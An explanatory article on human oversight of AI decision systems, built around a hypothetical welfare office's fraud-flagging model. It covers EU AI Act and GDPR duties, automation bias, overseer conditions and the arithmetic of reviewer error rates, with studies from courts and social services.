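# Human oversight of AI systems and the disclosure of safety measures and ethical review before deployment

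## The three tasks and who is responsible for them

Public authorities, employers and hospitals use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a benefit, a job interview or a scan. Companies also sell general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and AI agents, which use software tools to take a series of actions with little human input. All of these systems make mistakes, and the people they harm usually had no say in choosing the system. Lawmakers and researchers therefore ask three things of the organisations that build and run a system before they use it on people. Named persons must be able to watch the system and stop it, the organisations must disclose their safety measures and ethical review, and someone else must be able to check the disclosure.

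### An invented welfare office

A hypothetical welfare office handles 10,000 applications a year. A model reads each one and recommends either "clear" or "investigate", which means that a caseworker should look for fraud or error before the office pays. The model is wrong in 8% of cases, or 800 times a year. Over 250 working days, the office handles 40 applications a day, and about three of them get a wrong recommendation.

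The 800 errors are of two kinds. A wrong "investigate" harms the applicant by delaying money that the household needs and has a right to. An applicant who waits several extra weeks may never learn that a model caused the delay. A wrong "clear" harms the office, which pays a claim that somebody should have checked. The 8% figure doesn't show how many errors are of each kind.

### What the tasks consist of

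Human oversight is the assigned task of watching an AI system in use and stepping in to prevent or reduce harm. The person assigned this task is the overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, insists that an organisation has to designate overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure, because having a human nearby is not enough. It judges oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe, and describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve that. In a handover, people take over when the system fails, as when caseworkers process applications by hand during a breakdown. In error detection, they find and correct some of the 800 wrong recommendations. For synergy, they must also leave the 9,200 right recommendations alone, until the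 office with its model makes fewer mistakes than either the model or the caseworkers would alone.

Disclosure means giving people outside the project information about a system's safety mechanisms and its ethical review. A safety mechanism is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent harm, such as a filter, an access limit or a stop function. An ethical review is a structured examination, before a system is used, of whom it may harm and whether anyone should use it at all. In most laws, it takes the form of a written impact assessment. Verification means checking what an organisation has disclosed against evidence. An audit is verification by a party other than the developer.

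Each of these tasks is weak without the others. Suppose the welfare model does badly on self-employed applicants with irregular incomes, and the company that built it knows this but has not told the office. The caseworkers then divide their attention evenly among 40 files a day, although most of the errors are in a handful of them. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, reflects this dependence. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the online text of the Act's rule on oversight, requires that overseers be able to understand a system's relevant "capacities and limitations", which they can hardly do if nobody discloses them.

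Disclosure also fails without oversight. The office could publish the 8% error rate on its website and still send out all 800 wrong recommendations if no caseworker has the power to change them. If the company states that its model ignores nationality, but nobody tests whether postcode or first language carries the same information into the result, applicants have no evidence that the safeguard works. An ethical review might also approve the model because caseworkers look at every recommendation, when no one has measured how many errors they catch. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it. The review would present the caseworkers' checks as a safeguard, and the caseworkers would be blamed when those checks failed.

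### Provider, deployer and affected person

The AI Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the Act's definitions for businesses. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. If the welfare office buys its model from a software company, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. If the office builds the model with its own staff, it is both, because the definitions cover public authorities as well as firms. The applicants are the affected persons, meaning the people the system's output helps to make decisions about.

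The Act sets the heaviest duties for high-risk systems, which are those with uses it lists as needing strict safeguards. Before selling one, a provider must manage the system's risks, govern the data, make the system keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must also enter the system in an EU database and supply instructions for use, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. The office learns about the system's limits mainly from these instructions.

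The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The welfare office must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that use according to the instructions creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the supervising authority. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. A public authority that finds its system missing from the EU database may not use it. The office must also tell applicants, who have no duties themselves, that a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

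The provider decides what an overseer can see and which controls exist, and the deployer decides who does the overseeing and how much time they have. Oversight can therefore fail even when one party does its part well, and each can blame the other. For example, a provider might design a clear override button for an office that gives its caseworkers only two minutes per file, or an office might appoint excellent caseworkers to oversee a system that shows them only a single word.

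More than two parties are often involved. A general-purpose model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds parts such as a user interface, so the company that sells the welfare system may have built it on another company's model. The provider then depends on its supplier for knowledge of how the model fails. The amended Act requires the provider and supplier to specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give, with an exception for some free and open-source components. This requirement appears in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a readable copy of the amendments kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation.

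### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI often mix up the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process would not produce a decision unless they acted, and on the loop if it would finish anyway but they can prevent, change or override the result. Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with an older scale that ranks automation by degree. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Although these are adjacent levels on the scale, a human who does nothing blocks the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6.

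In the welfare office, a caseworker who must sign every recommendation before it takes effect is in the loop, even if he or she signs carelessly. If recommendations take effect overnight unless a supervisor cancels them, the supervisor is on the loop. One person can hold both positions for different parts of the work, for example by signing each "investigate" recommendation and spot-checking the "clear" decisions that take effect automatically.

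A person on the loop who sees a decision before it takes effect can still help the applicant concerned, but reading last week's logs only lets them improve later decisions, by changing a setting or asking the provider to retrain the model. Baum and Laux add an anticipatory form of oversight, in which a person sets limits on the system before it runs and revises them with experience. For example, the office might decide that a missing document alone may never lead to an "investigate". They think this form may remain workable for AI agents where the others do not, because agents may act too quickly and too often for anyone to follow.

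The distinction is useful for interpreting EU law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers widely read it as requiring someone in the loop. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight. Baum and Laux argue that these requirements are different and that oversight is always an on-the-loop role, held by someone the organisation has prepared to monitor the system and placed where they can intervene. A caseworker who must click "approve" 40 times a day, and does so without judgment, satisfies a formal test of human presence but does not oversee the system.

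Small organisations will find this strict reading hard to follow. Article 14 itself covers systems that give recommendations to a human decision-maker, and in many offices the person who signs is the only plausible overseer. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, but they treat the combination as a design problem because someone who works inside a process has less distance from it. They suggest that a second person, independent of the daily work, could look at patterns across many cases, and that the software could show caseworkers where their judgment departs from an independent benchmark. Even readers who reject their terminology can take from this the practical rule that counting signatures does not measure oversight.

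The reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A caseworker who sees "investigate" beside a name opens the file looking for problems, and a gap in the bank statements that would have seemed ordinary now looks like concealment. Experience strengthens the habit. When 92 of every 100 recommendations have proved right, agreeing is sensible on any single file, but a caseworker who always agrees also accepts the eight that are wrong. The Act requires only that providers supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of the tendency, which is less than being able to resist it. Having people supervise the system instead of deciding each case does not remove the difficulty either, since, as Baum and Laux point out, supervisors need constant vigilance and have less practice and involvement to sustain it. How far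 overseers give in to the bias is an empirical question.

### The EU AI Act and its dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk. It prohibits some practices, such as most uses of AI to detect employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems carry the duties described above. A third tier, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, carries transparency duties, such as telling a chatbot's users that they are dealing with a machine. The Act places no requirements on the remaining systems, which were estimated at 85% of the total at the time of the original proposal, according to the European Commission. General-purpose models have separate rules.

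An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring and access to public benefits. Annex I lists EU product laws, and AI is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, certain products covered by those laws. The welfare model falls under Annex III, and it remains high-risk even though a human acts after it. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a collection of worked examples, describes a nearly identical system that flags benefit applications for further investigation before a human case handler takes over. The Commission classes it as high-risk because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or possible refusal. Software that only decides which official should receive an application is not high-risk.

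The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in the summer of 2026. The table combines the regulation's dates with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first prohibitions |
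| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models (from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |
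| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

At the end of 2026, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to the welfare office, but data protection law does. The amendment also softened a general duty on staff knowledge of AI, which already applies. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

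In the United States, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. These laws apply to their developers and would not cover a welfare office that uses one.

### The dispute over the delay

The amendment delayed the rules for Annex III uses by 16 months from their original start date of 2 August 2026. According to the regulation's preamble, the reason was that the technical standards setting out how providers can comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise providers. The EU also judged that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. The European Commission had first proposed linking the start to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, hoping for greater clarity and predictability, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

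Critics of the delay object mainly to its effect on systems sold before the rules begin. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The original law included this exemption, but the delay lets more systems qualify. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) collected the objections while the amendment was still under negotiation. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave the example of a hiring system that reaches the market before December 2027 and may then remain exempt indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and predicted that companies would rush their riskiest products to market, since those carry the most obligations.

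The prediction of a rush may prove wrong. The text of the law supports the point about the exemption, and the final version makes it clearer. A provider that lawfully sold or put into service one unit of a system before the date may keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Late standards are a good reason to delay the rules, but they don't justify keeping a system sold during the delay exempt once the standards exist.

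The exemption affects some people more than others. Because the welfare office is a public authority, it and the provider of its model must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the model dates from 2026. A private employer with a hiring model of the same age has no such deadline. How far the rules protect job applicants will depend largely on what regulators count as a significant change in design. Software companies revise their products often, so a strict reading would bring most old systems under the rules within a few years, while a lenient one would leave them out. Under either reading, a provider that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to leave an old model unchanged.

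## Assigning overseers and giving them power to act

A welfare office that starts using its model now has to decide who will oversee it long before Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act apply. Each decision limits the next, so the order matters. The office first names the harm it wants to prevent and finds the point at which a person can still prevent it. It needs to know both before it can sensibly choose the person, equip them and write down when they must step in.

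### From a named risk to a written rule

An instruction to "catch the model's mistakes" is too vague for a caseworker to act on. Suppose the office instead writes that the model tends to recommend "investigate" for self-employed applicants because their income varies, and that these households then wait weeks for money. Now the caseworker knows which files to read slowly and which page to check.

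The office also has to say which kind of error matters more. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, contrasts two cases in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). A bank that mistakes a payment for fraud inconveniences a customer, while a clinic that misses a breast cancer may endanger a life. Oversight in the welfare office exists mainly to protect applicants, so catching wrong "investigate" recommendations should probably take priority.

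Some risks do not show up in a single file. If the model flags applicants from one district twice as often as others, each flag may still look reasonable. The risks the office chooses to guard against therefore determine whether it needs someone who reads individual files, someone who reads totals, or both.

The overseer must act before a recommendation affects the applicant, which here means before the office sends a letter or holds back a payment. A caseworker who sees "investigate" before reaching a view tends to look for problems. To counter this, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, discuss withholding the output until the reviewer has reached a view. The caseworker would record "clear" or "investigate" before the software showed the model's answer. This takes longer, and people are less willing to accept systems that force them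 to think first.

An overseer's knowledge of benefit rules matters more than their knowledge of software. The overseer should also have no duty that conflicts with oversight, as a team leader responsible for processing times would, since they have a reason to approve quickly. Adding people doesn't automatically help. When Gaube and colleagues tried their planning template on a hiring system, writing down the roles revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave problems to the other.

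The overseer then needs information, authority and time. Gaube and colleagues split information into whether the relevant signs are available, whether the overseer notices them and whether the overseer interprets them correctly. For example, an applicant's income history might be missing from the screen or hidden behind three menus. A caseworker might also see it but misread it because they don't know that roofers often earn nothing in January.

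The last step is to write a rule for when staff should intervene. It might require a caseworker to override the model when a document contradicts its stated reason, to consult a supervisor when records conflict, and to report a third similar error in one week. It should also name who may stop the model altogether. According to the EDPS, many organisations never write such a rule, which leaves their staff unsure whether they may challenge an output.

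### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 spells out the provider's duty to design a high-risk system for effective oversight. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the wording in a marked-up text of the Act. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the assigned overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

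- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies, which in the office includes knowing about the trouble with irregular incomes;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, so that nobody reads "investigate" as "fraud";
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

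An office that uses a model to process applications has to plan what a safe state would be once the model is stopped. If stopping the model also stops payments, nobody will dare to do it, so applications should pass to staff who can process them by hand.

The provider can build oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and the instructions for use must describe them. Under Article 26, the deployer may organise its own staff and resources, but the people it assigns to oversight must be competent, trained, supported and authorised to act. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per overseer, or mentions performance targets.

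This division of duties fits automation bias poorly. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that only the provider has an explicit duty concerning the bias, although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and the working environment. They fear that providers will treat a warning in the manual as enough to meet this duty. They think the law should be read as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias, and that deployers should share the duty for the causes they control. A regulator would still struggle to prove a breach, because one wrong approval rarely shows why the person approved. Time stamps may help, since a log in which a caseworker approved 40 files 20 seconds apart is better evidence than any single decision.

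Training is subject to two standards. Before the 2026 amendment softened it, the general duty in Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use it in an informed way. Article 26 is stricter and requires the people assigned to oversight to have the necessary training. An office that gives all its staff a short online course may therefore satisfy Article 4 and still have nobody qualified to oversee the model. The EDPS recommends that overseers' training include real examples of the system's failures, because research suggests that encountering failures in training reduces automation bias.

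Remote biometric identification systems recognise people at a distance, usually without their participation, by comparing features such as faces with a database. For these systems, the Act bars deployers from acting on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must identify those people. Separate checks catch more false matches. If each checker alone would wrongly confirm one false match in five, two independent checkers would both confirm only one in 25, but if the second follows the first, the figure remains one in five.

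The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second checker where the person concerned has the most to lose.

### When a signature does not make a decision human

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies to the office, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. A welfare office would normally have to rely on such a law, since a benefit claim is not a contract and an applicant who needs the money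 is hardly free to refuse consent.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) undermined the common assumption that a human signature takes an organisation outside Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

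The CJEU disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and it relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such a determining role. Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, the scoring company would owe people no explanation because it had only prepared the decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

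The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another. In the welfare office, the model and the caseworker belong to the same organisation, so the ruling doesn't settle the matter. The general test Laux and Ruschemeier draw from the ruling is whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated decision, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. They also say the level of human involvement the GDPR requires remains unclear.

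The rate at which reviewers agree with a model is useful evidence only when compared with the model's error rate. The office's model is right in 92% of cases, so a perfect reviewer would agree with it 92% of the time. If caseworkers agree in 99% of cases, they change at most 100 recommendations a year, and at least 700 of the 800 errors remain. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to judge how much danger a person faces from domestic violence. Officers accepted its advice 95% of the time, according to an audit that the EDPS cites. That figure could reflect a good system or inattentive officers.

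EDPS calls oversight meaningful when it improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. This is practical advice, not a reading of the law, but it suggests that an office should be able to prove from its logs that caseworkers opened the underlying documents and sometimes changed the result, and that their changes were not reversed. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, EDPS advises the organisation to presume that the process is automated and to design its oversight accordingly.

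### What happens when one condition is missing

Legal duties cover what an organisation must provide, while Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, consider what overseers need to reduce risks. They argue that overseers are effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The argument is conceptual, not experimental, and it deliberately leaves open how much of each is enough. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a ranking of university applicants may need only the right to disregard it. Each condition can be tested by imagining an otherwise well-run welfare office without it.

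Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A caseworker lacks it if she sees that the model has wrongly flagged a self-employed plumber and changes the result to "clear", but a supervisor changes it back. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a pseudo-option. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal right to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above.

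Now suppose that the caseworkers can override freely but see only the word "investigate" or "clear", with no reasons or documents. They know that 8% of recommendations are wrong, so they change 8% of them at random. On average, 64 of these 800 changes correct an error and 736 make a correct recommendation wrong. The office ends the year with 1,472 errors instead of 800. Overseers who have power but lack epistemic access can therefore be worse than no oversight. The information they need may also be held by the model's supplier. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, warn that gaps in a supplier's disclosures can weaken an employer's oversight of a hiring system.

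Self-control means that overseers can choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping their attention on the work. A caseworker who reads all 40 of the day's files has long stretches with nothing to find, and by the 38th file may be too tired to take in the decisive bank statement. Sterz and colleagues accept that monitoring can be so dull that no normal person could stay attentive. In that case, the problem is the job itself, and assigning a more conscientious employee will not solve it.

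A caseworker with power, knowledge and attention may still lack fitting intentions. For example, they may prefer to close files quickly if their bonus depends on closing 200 a week. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because policies and targets rewarded volume. An employer can't inspect motives directly, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that satisfying, motivating work makes fitting intentions more likely. One simple measure would be to tell caseworkers what happened to the applicants whose recommendations they changed.

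The conditions are less independent than they seem when each is removed separately. Time pressure reduces what overseers can know and, in extreme cases, leaves them no time to act. Exhaustion harms attention, knowledge and motivation at the same time. If an office finds that its overseers are failing, it should therefore look at their workload before rewriting the training course.

### Three layers of oversight

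A caseworker who meets all four conditions still sees only individual files. If four caseworkers share the 40 daily applications, each sees fewer than one wrong recommendation a day. One of them may correct two self-employed applicants' files in a week without suspecting a pattern. Gaube and colleagues therefore argue that oversight often needs at least three layers, each with its own information and way to intervene.

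Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm, which is the caseworkers' job in the office. Systemic oversight means reviewing many cases together and changing the system, the task or the organisation. An analyst might compare override rates every month, find that caseworkers reverse recommendations for self-employed applicants far more often, and ask the provider to retrain the model. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer could insist on the retraining if the provider delays, or suspend the model's use for self-employed applicants in the meantime.

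The layers help only if information passes between them. If caseworkers correct an error without recording the reason, they protect one applicant but leave the analyst with nothing to count. An analyst who discovers a weakness has to tell the caseworkers so they can watch for it until the provider fixes the model. A small office may give two of these roles to one person, since the framework describes roles, not job titles, but it still has to reserve time for each.

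Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They showed that people could use it to find gaps in responsibility, but did not measure whether the resulting arrangements prevent harm. Real-time oversight also requires a person to keep up with the system, which people often cannot do with AI agents.

### Every file, exceptions or a sample

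The office must also decide how many recommendations a person will read. At 12 minutes each, reading 10,000 files a year takes 2,000 hours. If a full-time employee has about 1,600 hours left after holidays, training and meetings, that is one and a quarter posts. At two minutes each, the work takes about 333 hours, or about a fifth of a post.

To compare the alternatives, suppose the model recommends "investigate" for 2,000 applicants and "clear" for 8,000, and that 500 of the "investigate" recommendations and 300 of the "clear" recommendations are wrong.

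| Arrangement | Files read | Hours a year | Errors in the files read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file, 12 minutes | 10,000 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Every file, 2 minutes | 10,000 | 333 | 800 |
| Every "investigate", 12 minutes | 2,000 | 400 | 500 |
| Random 5% afterwards, 12 minutes | 500 | 100 | about 40 |

The last column gives the most that overseers could catch, and they may catch fewer. In two minutes, a caseworker can read the recommendation and a summary but can hardly compare six months of bank statements with a declaration of income. The second arrangement is therefore probably less thorough than the first, although it has the same maximum and saves 1,667 hours. An office with only 400 hours available would probably do better to read 2,000 files properly than 10,000 badly, but only a test of its own caseworkers could confirm that.

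Review by exception means that people read only the cases a rule selects, so its value depends on whom the rule leaves out. In the welfare office, reading every "investigate" recommendation covers all the applicants wrongly flagged by the model, and the office itself bears the loss from the 300 wrong "clear" recommendations. In the hiring process that Punzi and colleagues describe, by contrast, software scores applicants and recruiters read only the shortlisted files, so a good candidate ranked too low may never reach a human reader. Article 22 may also apply to cases that nobody reads, because a rejection that takes effect without human involvement looks like a solely automated decision.

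The rule can also select cases by uncertainty. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers containing the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set holds only "clear", the recommendation takes effect. If it holds both "clear" and "investigate", a caseworker decides. This directs human time to doubtful cases, but the guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may hold for applicants in general and fail for the self-employed. The EDPS warns more broadly against assuming that a system will hand over control in unusual situations, because it may not detect that they are unusual.

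Sampling files later is the least expensive option, but it also helps individual applicants the least. A random 5% of the year's files would contain about 40 errors, which the office would find only after the letters had gone out. The other 760 errors would stay hidden unless applicants complained. The sample would still give the office a useful estimate of the overall error rate. If 40 of 500 recommendations prove wrong, the office can be 95% confident that the rate is between roughly 6% and 10%.

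A simple random sample gives much less precise estimates for small groups. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, a random sample of 500 files would include only about 50 of them. If ten of those 50 recommendations were wrong, the group's true error rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. If the office instead drew half of the 500 files from the self-employed and found the same rate of error, the range would narrow to about 15% to 25%. The EDPS likewise recommends samples that represent different groups, and closer scrutiny where risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

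The office could combine these arrangements by reading every "investigate" recommendation before it takes effect and checking a random 5% of the "clear" recommendations before payment. This would take 480 hours, about a quarter of the time needed to read everything at 12 minutes each, and a caseworker would see up to 515 of the 800 errors. The analyst could also use the sampled "clear" files to estimate regularly how many errors nobody else sees.

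### Responsibility without authority

Suppose that an applicant loses her flat after her case is wrongly marked "investigate". The caseworker who signed her file had two minutes to read it, no income history on the screen and a manager who disliked overrides. An inquiry that starts from the signature will find human error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the caseworker's position. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the overseer takes the blame for an outcome they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

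EDPS notes that the label "pilot error" often hides poor training, flawed procedures or badly designed controls, and it warns against scapegoating the people who supervise automated decisions. If a controller misses a critical alert because there were more alerts than one person could handle, investigators should ask why there were so many.

The conditions for effective oversight explain why such blame is misplaced. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. The caseworker with two minutes and a hostile manager had too little of at least the first two. Overseers seem to sense when they lack knowledge and causal power. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a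 weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. An organisation that appoints overseers in name only may therefore have people who take the blame but do not feel that the outcome depends on them.

Overseers should still answer for some of what they do. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who must explain their decisions will often pay closer attention, and a caseworker who had the time, the documents and the authority but approved everything unread deserves criticism. Responsibility can also be shared, so a careless caseworker does not excuse an office that ignored repeated warnings. But if caseworkers must file a report only when they override the model, agreeing with it becomes the safe choice. The office could instead ask for a short reason in a random selection of overrides and agreements.

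It should also record its own decisions about oversight, including the minutes allowed per file, the targets in force, the warnings caseworkers raised and the overrides managers reversed. An inquiry could then trace the approval of the applicant's file to the person who set the two-minute limit.

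## Testing whether overseers catch errors

A welfare office can give its caseworkers time, documents and authority and still not know how many of the model's 800 wrong recommendations they correct. Planners tend to assume a figure. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), for example, simulates a system that flags likely payment errors in SNAP, the main US food-benefit programme, and assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors they review. Such a figure shouldn't be taken for granted, because in experiments in law, medicine, hiring and social services, some overseers caught most of a system's errors, others caught few, and many also changed outputs that were right.

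### When review adds errors

Two rates determine whether review helps. The catch rate, d, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of its right outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. If the system's own error rate is e and the decision has only two possible answers, the error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The left-hand term is the number of errors the overseer missed, and the right-hand term is the number the overseer introduced. Suppose the caseworkers catch half of the model's 800 errors and wrongly change 5% of its 9,200 correct recommendations. They correct 400 errors but introduce 460, so the office ends the year with 860 errors, 60 more than it would have had without review.

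Review reduces errors only if f, the share of right recommendations that caseworkers change, is smaller than ed/(1 − e), where e is the model's error rate and d is the catch rate. With an error rate of 8% and a catch rate of 50%, that limit is about 4.3%. Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 11.5 to 1, so a caseworker has to be more than 11.5 times as likely to change a wrong one as a right one. A more accurate model raises the required ratio. If the model were wrong in only 2% of cases, the ratio would have to exceed 49.

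Review reduces errors in the "investigate" files but increases them in the "clear" files, which the total does not show. The earlier example assumed that 500 of the 2,000 "investigate" recommendations and 300 of the 8,000 "clear" recommendations are wrong. With the same two rates, caseworkers who review the "investigate" files remove 250 errors and add 75. In the "clear" files they remove 150 errors and add 385, each of which is an applicant the office now investigates without good reason. An office that reviewed only the "investigate" files would finish with 625 errors.

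Telling caseworkers to be more suspicious may make things worse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, applies signal detection theory to checking. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong statements from right ones, from their readiness to object. Sensitivity is Φ⁻¹(d) − Φ⁻¹(f), where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. It is about 1.64 for the caseworkers in the example. The table holds sensitivity at that value and changes only their readiness to object.

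| Readiness to object | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 13% | about 1,450 |
| As in the example | 50% | 5% | 860 |
| Low | 25% | 1% | about 690 |

The reluctant caseworkers catch the fewest errors, but their final decisions also contain the fewest. Their total of about 690 is close to the lowest that any of these caseworkers can reach without getting better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. A manager who praises staff for every error they catch pushes them towards the behaviour in the top row, and so does a test that counts only the errors caught.

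The lowest total may not be the best result, because some errors do more harm than others. If a wrong "investigate" does far more harm than a wrong "clear", the office may reasonably want caseworkers to overturn "investigate" more readily and accept that some claims will go unchecked.

### Evidence from courts and social services

When a person sued over a debt does not respond, a US court can grant the creditor a default judgment. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 default judgment requests a year and spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that checks each legal requirement, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and highlights the passage in the court file that supports its answer. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and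 gave each 12 cases, with or without the assistant.

Students with the assistant judged the average requirement 6.0% more accurately and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that unassisted students avoided. They were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but this difference is too small to rule out chance. The clearest gain was in spotting creditors who asked for more than their original claim allowed. Students rejected 94% of these requests with the assistant, compared with 61% without it. That result comes from only 18 reviews of defective requests. Students also had up to ten minutes per case, more than twice as long as court staff take.

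Caseworkers who advise applicants for food benefits did much worse when a chatbot gave them wrong suggestions. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles and gave each one 45 multiple-choice questions about the benefit rules. Thirty-one worked without a chatbot and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers set the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53% to 100%.

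Suggestions helped on average, and caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored 76%. On questions where the researchers deliberately gave some caseworkers a wrong suggestion, those caseworkers scored 18 percentage points lower than unaided caseworkers, who scored 38%. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of caseworkers could answer alone. They cut accuracy on those questions by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' estimates of how good their chatbot was had almost no correlation with how good it actually was (0.04).

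These caseworkers are the closest match to the welfare office, and their results are discouraging. They accepted wrong answers that they would have avoided alone, and they rejected enough right ones that they scored about 20 points below the best chatbots. But the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so they could check suggestions only against their memory. A caseworker with the applicant's bank statements and the rulebook should do better.

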